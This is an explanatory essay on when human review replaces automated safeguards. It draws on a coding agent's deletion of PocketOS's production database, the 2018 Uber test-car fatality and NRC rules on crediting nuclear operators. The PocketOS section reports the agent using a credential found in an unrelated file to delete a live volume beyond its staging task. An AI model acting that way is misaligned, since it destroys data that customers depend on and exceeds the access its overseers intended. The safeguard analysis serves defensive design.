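# When human review replaces other safeguards in AI agent systems

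## Human review, automated limits and layered safeguards

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act on a computer system, as well as answer questions about it. Coding agents such as Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands, edit files and call outside services. Other agents move data or spend money. Models sometimes misread a task, and an attacker can redirect an agent by planting text in a file or web page, a technique called prompt injection. People who deploy agents therefore add safeguards.

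Some safeguards are automated limits, technical restrictions that work without a person, such as a spending cap or a rule that blocks a command. Others depend on human review, in which a person checks an action, plan or decision and can stop it. Control substitution means removing or omitting one safeguard because another is present. For example, a company might drop the cap on the refunds its agent can issue because a supervisor approves each one.

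### One deletion and five safeguards

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depend on. PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and vehicle-tracking software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds. Five kinds of safeguard could have stopped that request or reduced the damage.

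A credential, such as a token, is a secret that proves to a service that its holder may use the service. The agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over the whole account, including the power to delete volumes. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to narrow a token. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), replied that tokens for a single workspace or project did exist, but conceded that the creation steps did not make it obvious which one to pick. A narrow credential makes harm less likely, because requests outside its scope fail, and limits the damage a misused token can do. How much it helps depends on how the service divides access. Railway's project tokens divide it by project and environment, so one made for production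 domains might still have been able to delete a production volume. Crane wanted tokens that also divide access by operation.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the operating system enforces these restrictions on shell commands. By default, sandboxed commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and connecting to a new network domain requires approval. Such a boundary could have kept the PocketOS agent from reaching the file with the token or Railway's address. It would have helped little if the agent's legitimate work involved Railway, because a list of permitted domains filters requests by destination, and a harmless query goes to the same place as a deletion. Sandboxes can reduce both the chance and the size of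 harm, because some harmful actions fail and the rest affect only what is inside the sandbox. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network boundaries, because an agent with open network access can send out secret keys, and one with open file access can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Blocking rules name actions that the agent may not take, which makes harm less likely but does not limit its size. Claude Code checks each action against deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a similar system in Codex, whose rules mark commands as allowed, forbidden or requiring a prompt and can include test examples. A rule against curl, the program that sent the PocketOS request, would have stopped the deletion, but the same request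 from a different program would have got through because such rules match the text of a command. Anthropic warns in its permissions documentation that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Written instructions change what a model tends to do, but they cannot block an action. PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project configuration, according to Crane, and the agent deleted the volume anyway.

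In an approval prompt, an agent asks a person to allow one action before it runs. Cursor requires approval for terminal commands by default but lets users turn the requirement off, and Crane did not say which setting PocketOS used. A prompt would have shown a command containing the word "volumeDelete" and an identification code instead of a name. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. A model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of the cause, but a hurried person could easily have made the same guess. An approval prompt lowers the chance of harm only to the extent that the person notices the problem, and it does not limit the damage from an action they approve.

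Backups reduce how much data the owner loses in a deletion, but they don't prevent the deletion itself. PocketOS first restored a copy three months old, because Railway's backups of the volume seemed to have been deleted with it. On the Saturday morning, rental offices had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway also kept disaster backups off site and had recovered all the data. A delay can also limit the loss by giving the user time to cancel a deletion. Railway delayed volume deletions made through its dashboard for 48 hours, during which the user could undo them, but it immediately carried out those that programs requested through its API.

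### Layers with holes

Accident researchers have a standard model for a loss like this one, in which several weak points coincide. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared the defenses of hazardous technologies to slices of Swiss cheese. Engineers build some layers, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Other layers rely on people, such as pilots and control room operators, or on procedures. Every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. Layered defense uses several safeguards, arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

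Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and they usually affect the defenses only briefly. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and managers, and they can lie dormant for years. At Chernobyl the operators switched off successive safety systems, which was an active failure, but Reason insisted that nearly all such acts can be traced back to earlier causes within the organisation. He was writing about people, but the distinction also fits PocketOS quite well, with the agent's request as the active failure and the account-wide token on disk as the latent condition.

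Removing an automated limit because a reviewer is present creates a latent condition, and it can cause both of the problems Reason described. It leaves a lasting gap in the safeguards, and it can make mistakes more likely in the remaining review, because the reviewer now has to catch dangerous actions that the limit would have stopped. Reason listed fatigue, time pressure and understaffing among the conditions that decisions higher up can produce. In agent systems, a familiar example is approval fatigue, where reviewers pay less attention after answering many approval prompts.

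People can strengthen the defences in this model as well as weaken them. Reason drew on studies of nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants that had few accidents, and counted timely human adjustment among their most important safeguards. A reviewer who knows the business may see that a request makes no sense today, which checking it against a list of forbidden commands will not reveal.

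The cheese picture is less helpful for judging how much protection a second layer adds. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a survey-based study of how people interpret the image, summarises it as holes that open at random and align by chance. Real safeguards can fail less randomly. Every safeguard has a catch rate, the share of dangerous actions it stops, and a miss rate, the share it lets through. If two safeguards miss unrelated things, their miss rates multiply and few dangerous actions pass both. Dependence, the tendency of two safeguards to miss the same dangerous actions, reduces that gain. Crane didn't know that a token made for domains could delete a volume, so he had no reason to write a rule blocking it, and he would have lacked the same knowledge when reading an approval prompt.

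### Adding a reviewer and replacing a limit

Course slides from UT Austin reduce agent permissions to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Adding a reviewer changes only when it must ask. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends running the agent in a sandbox and requiring a person to approve actions whose consequences can extend beyond it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, also treat approval and containment as separate patterns. In their scheme, automatic rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person judges the rest. They still want nested limits on damage as a backstop to human review, because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together.

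Replacing an automated limit with human review changes what the agent can access. Suppose a team's agent can delete tables only in a test database, and the team adds an approval prompt before each deletion. If a reviewer carelessly approves one, the team loses a test table. Now suppose the team gives the agent a production credential because somebody checks every deletion. The reviewer sees the same prompt, but a careless approval now deletes live customer data.

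Replacing another safeguard with human review can be legitimate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term *compensating controls* for measures that an organisation uses "in lieu of" the standard ones, provided they give equivalent or comparable protection. An approval prompt can meet that condition when it replaces a blocking rule, if the reviewer catches about as much as the rule would have. It is hard to see how a prompt could meet it when replacing a backup, a delay or a spending cap, because those limit the size of harm and a prompt affects only its likelihood.

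Automated safeguards can also replace human review. When a user turns on the Claude Code sandbox, the program by default stops asking for approval before most sandboxed commands, and Anthropic's documentation says the boundary "substitutes" for a general prompt on shell commands. An automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, goes further. Codex has one named Guardian, which according to *Harness Engineering* blocks the action if the check times out or returns a malformed answer. The reverse, in which human review replaces an automated limit, can happen at three points.

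### Three forms of control substitution

**The designer removes the limit or never builds it.** The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns users that Claude Code has no file restrictions by default, so a command can reach protected data or authentication keys once someone approves it. The sandbox is also off until a user or administrator turns it on. These defaults rely on human approval where a limit could have been set, so they may be an example of this form, though they don't show why Anthropic chose them.

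**The user widens the agent's permissions.** A developer might give an agent an administrator's token, believing that nothing runs without approval. This would be risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels better protected. Users can also widen permissions at the approval prompt. Claude Code often offers an option to allow a shell command and stop asking about it, and it saves that choice as a rule for later sessions in the same repository. A user who grants broad permissions while reading every command can later stop reading, and the permissions remain. Cursor, for example, advises against its "Run Everything" setting but provides it, and turning it on does not revoke a broad credential. A hard limit, which is an automated limit that the person at the prompt cannot override, prevents some of this. In Claude Code, administrators can set deny rules that no user setting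 overrides, and a strict sandbox mode removes the option of retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox.

**The vendor treats a fault as acceptable because a person approved.** Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes a 2026 case. The security company Adversa AI reported a weakness in what happens after a developer opens a project and accepts "Yes, I trust this folder". Anthropic declined the report because its threat model counts that answer as consent to everything the project ships, including definitions of the outside tools that the agent will connect to. Adversa AI accepted this boundary but disputed whether the dialog tells developers enough about what they are agreeing to. Anthropic's general security guidance also makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before they approve them. Assigning responsibility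 this way is common and does not by itself show that anyone left out a limit. Declining to change the product because the user consented comes much closer to showing that.

### Whether the reviewer was the reason

A system that has a reviewer and lacks a limit is not yet a case of control substitution. The limit may have gone for reasons that have nothing to do with the reviewer:

- **False alarms.** A limit that keeps blocking safe work annoys everyone, and Huang and Zhou note that rules which sort actions too coarsely do exactly this.
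- **Cost.** Somebody has to write and maintain the limit. The finer its distinctions, the heavier that burden becomes.
- **Technical conflict.** Some programs do not run inside a sandbox at all.
- **Speed.** Checks and delays hold up work that people want done quickly.

These explanations can be true alongside substitution. A team might switch off a limit because of false alarms but justify the decision by pointing to the reviewer. Whether this is substitution depends on whether the team would have switched off the limit without a reviewer. A case counts as control substitution only if at least one of three kinds of evidence supports it.

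The most direct evidence that human review replaced an automated limit is a statement from the people who made the decision that they could do without the limit because a person was checking. Such a statement is stronger evidence if it dates from the decision itself, because after an accident an organisation has reasons to say it was relying on the reviewer. The order of events is also evidence if the organisation removed the limit after it introduced the reviewer or began relying on the reviewer more. Order alone is weaker evidence, because a deadline or a new software version in the same week could also explain the removal. There may also be evidence that the organisation would have kept the limit without the reviewer, for instance if it keeps the same limit wherever nobody is checking.

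Claude Code offers a small example of that last comparison. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. In Manual mode, a person can approve the retry. In a mode that never asks, Claude Code denies it. In these two modes, the command can run outside the sandbox only if a person is there to approve it, which suggests that the reviewer makes the exception possible. However, Anthropic provides the retry because some tools are incompatible with the sandbox. The comparison is also imperfect because another mode skips permission prompts and lets the retry run.

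Railway's missing delay fails the test. If Railway had left out the 48-hour delay because a person was checking, the delay should have been missing from the dashboard, where a person clicks and confirms. Instead, it was missing from the API, where often no person is present. Abdelwahab attributed this to compatibility, since customers' automated deployment scripts had long relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request immediately. He added that a person running a command knows why they are running it, and that agents were stretching the assumptions behind the API. He did not say that Railway omitted the delay because its designers counted on a sensible person behind each request, although his remarks could be read as admitting that they had counted on one. Neither the order of events nor any comparison shows that this was the reason. The better-supported explanation is that Railway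 built the API for scripts and an agent then used it.

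## The Uber test car that relied on its operator to brake

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, to watch the road and the automated driving system and to take over in an emergency. Her job was a form of human review. This kind of review leaves less room for inattention than an approval prompt does, because an agent that asks for permission waits for an answer, while the car kept going unless she intervened.

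The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber told investigators what it had expected to happen in an emergency. The Railway case lacks such direct evidence.

### The last six seconds

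The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes, most recently at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The timeline below combines the car's data with video of Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down toward the center console |
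| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "other" and "vehicle", predicting no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still predicting no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
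| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path and held back braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the steering wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

The car had lost some speed before the impact because it was slowing for a planned right turn. The data do not show whether the slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before impact had begun when Vasquez took the wheel.

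The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but more than four seconds passed before the software predicted a collision. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not determine her direction. It predicted that she would stay still or, when a classification lasted for a moment, that she would travel along the next lane like a vehicle or bicycle. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people, and Uber's training used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them.

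By 1.2 seconds before impact the car could no longer steer around her, and Uber's rules for emergencies applied. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. (Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road.) In an emergency the software held back braking for one second, a step called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take control during that second. If the danger remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent one, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had ruled out hard braking that would only make an impact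 less severe.

That last rule kept the car from braking hard for Herzberg, but the one-second delay mattered more. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when braking at the full 7 metres per second squared would have taken off only about 3 mph. The cap on how fast braking could build was also a serious restriction, because braking would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from zero to Uber's maximum, longer than the whole emergency lasted.

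A professor quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* estimated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the last 1.3 seconds, giving Herzberg a better chance of surviving. That would have required braking at about 6.5 metres per second squared from the first instant. Uber would have had to remove the delay and the cap on how quickly braking could build up, as well as the rule against braking to make a crash less severe.

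### What Volvo's brakes might have done

The car, a Volvo XC90, had another braking system, Volvo's City Safety. It can detect pedestrians and cyclists, warns the driver of a collision ahead, and brakes by itself if the driver does not respond. Uber had arranged for it to switch off during automated driving.

Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with City Safety on and no response from the driver, varying Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

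Those results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo simulated its own product, assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and had Herzberg walk in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety's pedestrian function also works only up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling between 43 and 44 mph when braking would have started. Independent tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, give the results some support. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed toward a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe, which seems about right.

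### Why the emergency braking was off

Uber gave different reasons for restricting its own braking and for switching off Volvo's. The test for control substitution gives a clearer result for the restriction on Uber's braking than for the decision to switch off Volvo's.

Uber held back its software's braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. According to Uber's explanation in the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, issued two months after the crash, the company had not enabled emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" and relied on the operator to intervene. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency.

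These explanations date from after the crash, so the design itself, which Uber settled beforehand, is better evidence. One of the two purposes of the one-second delay was to let the operator take control. It is also hard to believe that Uber would have sent a car onto public roads at 45 mph with these braking rules and nobody to brake. Uber wanted less automatic braking because of false alarms and thought it could manage without it because the car had an operator, which makes this a case of control substitution.

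Relying on the operator to brake was a poor design even for an attentive person. The software gave no alert when the one-second delay began, so the operator had to notice the danger unaided, and one second was too short to react. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact and started to turn the wheel only 0.02 seconds before it. Human review could have prevented this crash only if the operator had spotted Herzberg well before the software recognised an emergency.

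The case against turning off Volvo's system, City Safety, is weaker. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two companies' systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's command if both signaled it to brake. The way City Safety was used supports this explanation, since it was turned off only when the software drove the car. Someone sat behind the wheel whether or not the software was driving, so that person's presence cannot by itself explain why City Safety was turned off.

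But incompatibility does not explain why Uber tested on public roads without an equivalent. Uber could have solved the conflict first, or given its own software the same ability to brake. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. Uber probably tolerated the gap because it relied entirely on the operator in emergencies, but no statement from Uber connects her to this decision.

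Braking suddenly for a false alarm can cause a rear-end crash. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB did not attribute these to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre could be reasonable for software still in development, but objected to combining the delay with a design that would not brake just to make a crash less severe. Uber later phased out the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. This is only modest evidence that it never needed the delay, because by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph and had improved the software in other ways.

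### One operator instead of two

When Vasquez began training in the summer of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over. The other, an "event tagger", recorded anything unusual on a laptop from the passenger seat. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the person at the wheel would ideally call out obstacles and signs while the other confirmed that the software had detected them.

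In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two operators' jobs into one. It told the NTSB that a new dashboard tablet, which replaced the laptop, had made tagging simple enough for the driver to do, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the second operator could also have spotted hazards, and that their presence had reminded the first operator what the job required. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

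Employees who spoke to Wired gave conflicting accounts of why Uber moved to one operator per car. Some had heard that the technology was improving, and others that Uber wanted to spread labour costs over more miles. Uber denied that cost was a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said that a lone operator would typically test only more mature software. Managers were pressing staff to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber said its cars were driving 84,000 miles a week. This expansion might have been risk compensation, but commercial pressure could explain it equally well.

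Working alone and improvements in the software both made it harder to stay alert. People tend to monitor an automated system less carefully because it usually works, a tendency called automation complacency. Research reviewed by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, the car signaled her to take control once, about 19 minutes before the impact, and she did so within three seconds.

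The operator often wasn't watching the road. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down toward the bottom of the center console 34 percent of the time. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the previous lap, on the street where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

A camera inside the car recorded all of this, but nobody was watching the video. Uber said its managers made random spot checks, then conceded that these were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.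 One supervisor said managers did not want operators to think they were being spied on.

Uber therefore knew that some operators used their phones, but it could not know how many. It mostly checked operators after complaints, so it could miss those no colleague had reported, and an operator working alone had fewer colleagues to notice. Two of the dismissed operators told Wired that they would not have taken the photographs they were fired for if a second person had still been in the car. They had a reason to shift the blame, but their account fits the NTSB's view of what the second operator contributed.

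Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain that some car operators seemed poorly trained. He urged them to put a second operator back in each car and said that a much smaller fleet would make an accident significantly less likely.

Uber had restricted the car's automatic braking, which made it more important for the operator to catch hazards. It also removed her partner, which made her less likely to catch them, and it had little idea how often she would. Nuclear regulators expect evidence that operators can do what a plant relies on them to do, but Arizona did not even require Uber to apply for permission to test. Arizona's only specific requirement was that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary.

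### What the NTSB found and what Uber changed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, and it traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the state transportation department's weak oversight of testing.

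The agency addressed braking in its 19 detailed findings but not in its probable-cause statement. It found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them "removed a layer of safety redundancy", as did removing the second operator. It also found that the rule against braking to reduce the severity of a crash had increased the risks of testing on public roads.

The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid or soften the crash. But the agency also wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. The human-factors site Visual Expert objects that this analysis contradicts the conclusion that Vasquez caused the crash. The two conflict less than they appear to, because a predictable lapse can still be a cause. But if the lapse was predictable,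 whoever designed the job has to provide the remedy. The NTSB seems to have agreed, since it addressed its recommendations to federal and state authorities, an association of state motor vehicle officials, and Uber. It wanted developers to explain, before receiving permission to test, how they would manage inattentive operators.

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It had strengthened both the automatic braking and the human review:

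- **Braking.** Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on during automated driving.
- **Prediction.** The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
- **Operators.** Uber again put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

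Uber ran data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software and reported that this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started to brake early enough to prevent the crash. Uber was testing its own software on a crash it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one. The return of Volvo's system is more reassuring, because that system does not depend on Uber's software classifying an object correctly.

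### Who took the blame

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney for Yavapai County, Arizona, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and called for further investigation of Vasquez, Fortune (2019) reported. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

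NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the sentencing. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. They said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on her company phone, while the television show that investigators had found in her streaming records played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. She was not looking at the road, whichever phone she was looking at. Vasquez had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the dashboard tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted her.

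In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) had by then offered an explanation of why blame settles on people in the operator's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technological system even if nobody intends it to. Elish uses the term for cases where people hold the operator responsible although the operator had only limited control over what the automation did.

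Elish developed the idea from two earlier accidents. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and the operators shut off pumps they should have left running. Headlines blamed human error. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were used to monitoring the aircraft more than flying it. They failed to recover from a stall, and news reports focused on their confusion. She noted that in the Uber case, attention turned to the operator soon after video from inside the car appeared, and Tempe's police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

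One objection is that Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition allows. She could have braked at any moment, and the NTSB thought she would have had time if she had been watching. She was also breaking a rule she had learned in training, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island misread a confusing situation while trying to do their jobs. But she could not restore the automatic braking or bring back the second operator, and the car did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for looking away, but that does not excuse Uber for a design in which one person's glance at a phone could be fatal.

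Uber also shared the blame with the operator. The Los Angeles Times opened its story on the preliminary findings with the disabled braking, and the NTSB criticised Uber at length. Uber closed its Arizona testing operation, eliminating about 300 jobs. Elish argues that in a moral crumple zone people still regard the technology as faultless, which is a poor description of the response to this crash. Her idea fits the criminal case better, since prosecutors charged the operator and declined to charge Uber.

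Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way, but she observes that "human error" usually refers to the operator and seldom to the designers. She also says that not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone, and gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She infers that operators are most exposed to blame immediately after a highly publicised accident. In Tempe, a long inquiry did not protect the operator, and prosecutors charged Vasquez ten months after the NTSB had published its findings about Uber.

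## Nuclear plants that credited operators in place of automatic systems

Uber relied on its operator to brake in an emergency, but it had little idea how often an operator would do so in time. An American nuclear plant has to justify that kind of reliance in writing. Its safety analysis describes the accidents the plant must withstand and shows how equipment and staff would handle each one. The plant *credits* an operator action when this analysis depends on it. For example, if the analysis shows the reactor staying cool because someone closes a valve within ten minutes, the plant has credited closing the valve. Operators would do many other useful things in an accident, but the plant cannot use those to show that it is safe.

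Most safety systems in nuclear plants start automatically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, originally let them credit operators in only a few cases. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned plants of a recent rise in changes that credited operators in place of automatic systems, perhaps inappropriately. These changes often didn't adequately account for how operators would perform, and the NRC had already taken enforcement action against some plants.

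These operators carry out the protective step themselves, whereas someone who reviews an AI agent's requests allows or blocks a step the agent proposes. But the plant makes a similar trade, accepting weaker equipment because a person is there. Its reasons are also easier to establish than Uber's, since a plant records its reliance on an operator when it decides to credit that person.

### Prairie Island and Salem

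In June 1995, staff at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota questioned whether an emergency intake line could supply enough river water to the cooling pumps after an earthquake. A test that November showed the line delivered less water than the flow in the plant's safety analysis, even at normal river levels. Calculations showed it would also fall short when the river was low.

Under the plant's plan, operators would reduce the demand for water after an earthquake by shutting off cooling water to nonessential equipment. The plan gave them time to do this by assuming that the ordinary intake canal, which was not designed to survive an earthquake, would remain usable for at least an hour and that the river would not drop to its low level during that hour.

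The NRC objected to both parts of the plan because the original safety analysis had never evaluated the canal for this purpose, and because operators who missed a step or took a wrong one could cause failures that nobody had studied. The agency took enforcement action involving a civil penalty. Operators would have had an hour to shut off some cooling loads only if the canal survived, and the earthquake that made the job necessary could also have destroyed it.

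If a pipe breaks at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey and the reactor loses coolant, emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs out, the pumps must be switched to the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment building, a step called switchover. Operators originally did the whole switchover by hand. In 1989 the NRC approved a design that moved several valves automatically, although operators still had to perform more than ten actions. The new design kept water flowing to the reactor throughout the switchover and left fewer opportunities for human error.

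The plant recalculated the timing in 1995 and 1996, this time allowing for variation between operators, a new communication routine, faster drainage of the tank and worse equipment failures. It found that in some accidents operators might not finish before the water reached a second, lower alarm level, at which their procedures required them to stop the pumps. In March 1996 the plant adopted procedures that allowed the interruption. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-60* (1997) gives the figures for two accidents.

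| Accident | Time allotted for switchover | Time until operators must stop the pumps | Time without pumped water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small pipe break | 11.8 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Break in an accumulator line | 12.9 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 5 minutes |

Information Notice 97-78 gives 11.3 minutes for the small break, and neither notice explains the difference.

The licensee thought the gap in flow was tolerable because it had calculated how long the flow could stop with the reactor core still under water. It also wanted to give operators as much time as possible. The NRC was not persuaded, because an interruption could uncover the fuel and let it heat up again. Operators would also have to stop and restart pumps by hand, which the 1989 design had made unnecessary, and pump vendors advised against restarting a pump soon after stopping it.

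The evidence that operators could meet the new times was also poor. In the worst case, the valve between the tank and the pumps would fail to close automatically, and operators would have to take additional steps. Salem's simulator could not model that failure, and the plant left the additional steps out of its timed tests of crews, so the tests were easier than the job it was crediting operators with doing. Its analysis also ignored mistakes that operators could plausibly make.

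Salem later changed its procedures so that operators could finish without interrupting the flow, and it confirmed in the simulator that every crew could do so with time to spare. The NRC accepted this. Salem is a less clear case of control substitution than Prairie Island because the automatic valves stayed in place, although the plant had given up the continuous flow that the automation was there to protect.

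The NRC contrasted these cases with a change it had allowed. One plant modified the system that takes samples after an accident, so operators needed more steps to start it. The NRC accepted this for three reasons. The system did not directly help control an accident, so a mistake would barely affect the outcome. Operators had other ways to take samples if the equipment failed. Misusing the system would also not reduce the plant's safety margin. None of these reasons depended on operators doing the task well, which made the decision much easier than the one at Salem.

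### Rules for relying on an operator

In 1997 a plant could change its equipment and procedures without NRC approval unless the change raised an "unreviewed safety question". A change raised one if it might make an accident or equipment failure more likely or more harmful, create a new kind of accident or failure, or reduce a safety margin. The NRC expected that replacing an automatic action with a manual one would usually raise such a question. The plant could then make the change only if the NRC approved it first.

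The NRC was strictest about safety limits, which are bounds on conditions such as temperature and pressure that protect the reactor's fuel and cooling system. It wrote in its guidance that "operator action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection". Operators could still act to make the plant safe, but having someone ready to do a faulty automatic system's job did not justify declaring that system fit for service. For other automatic actions, the NRC thought a manual replacement was possible but unlikely to qualify, and expected it to last only until the plant could repair the automatic system.

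An industry standard, ANSI/ANS 58.8, also allowed a plant to assign a safety-related action to an operator only if a single error in one manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. Many approval prompts would fail this condition. For example, if a team has no usable backup of its production database, one mistaken approval of a deletion is enough to lose the data.

Reviewers at the NRC also looked at the job itself. According to the NRC, they typically considered nine matters:

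1. The specific actions the operator must take.
2. Harsh conditions the operator may face.
3. The routes in and out of the places where the operator must work.
4. The written procedures.
5. The training and qualifications the job requires.
6. Any additional people or equipment the operator needs.
7. The information that tells the control room whether to act and whether the action worked.
8. Whether the operator can recover from a plausible mistake, and how long that would take.
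9. How much the action matters to the plant's overall risk.

Uber's braking design, with its unannounced one-second delay, would have done badly on information and recovery.

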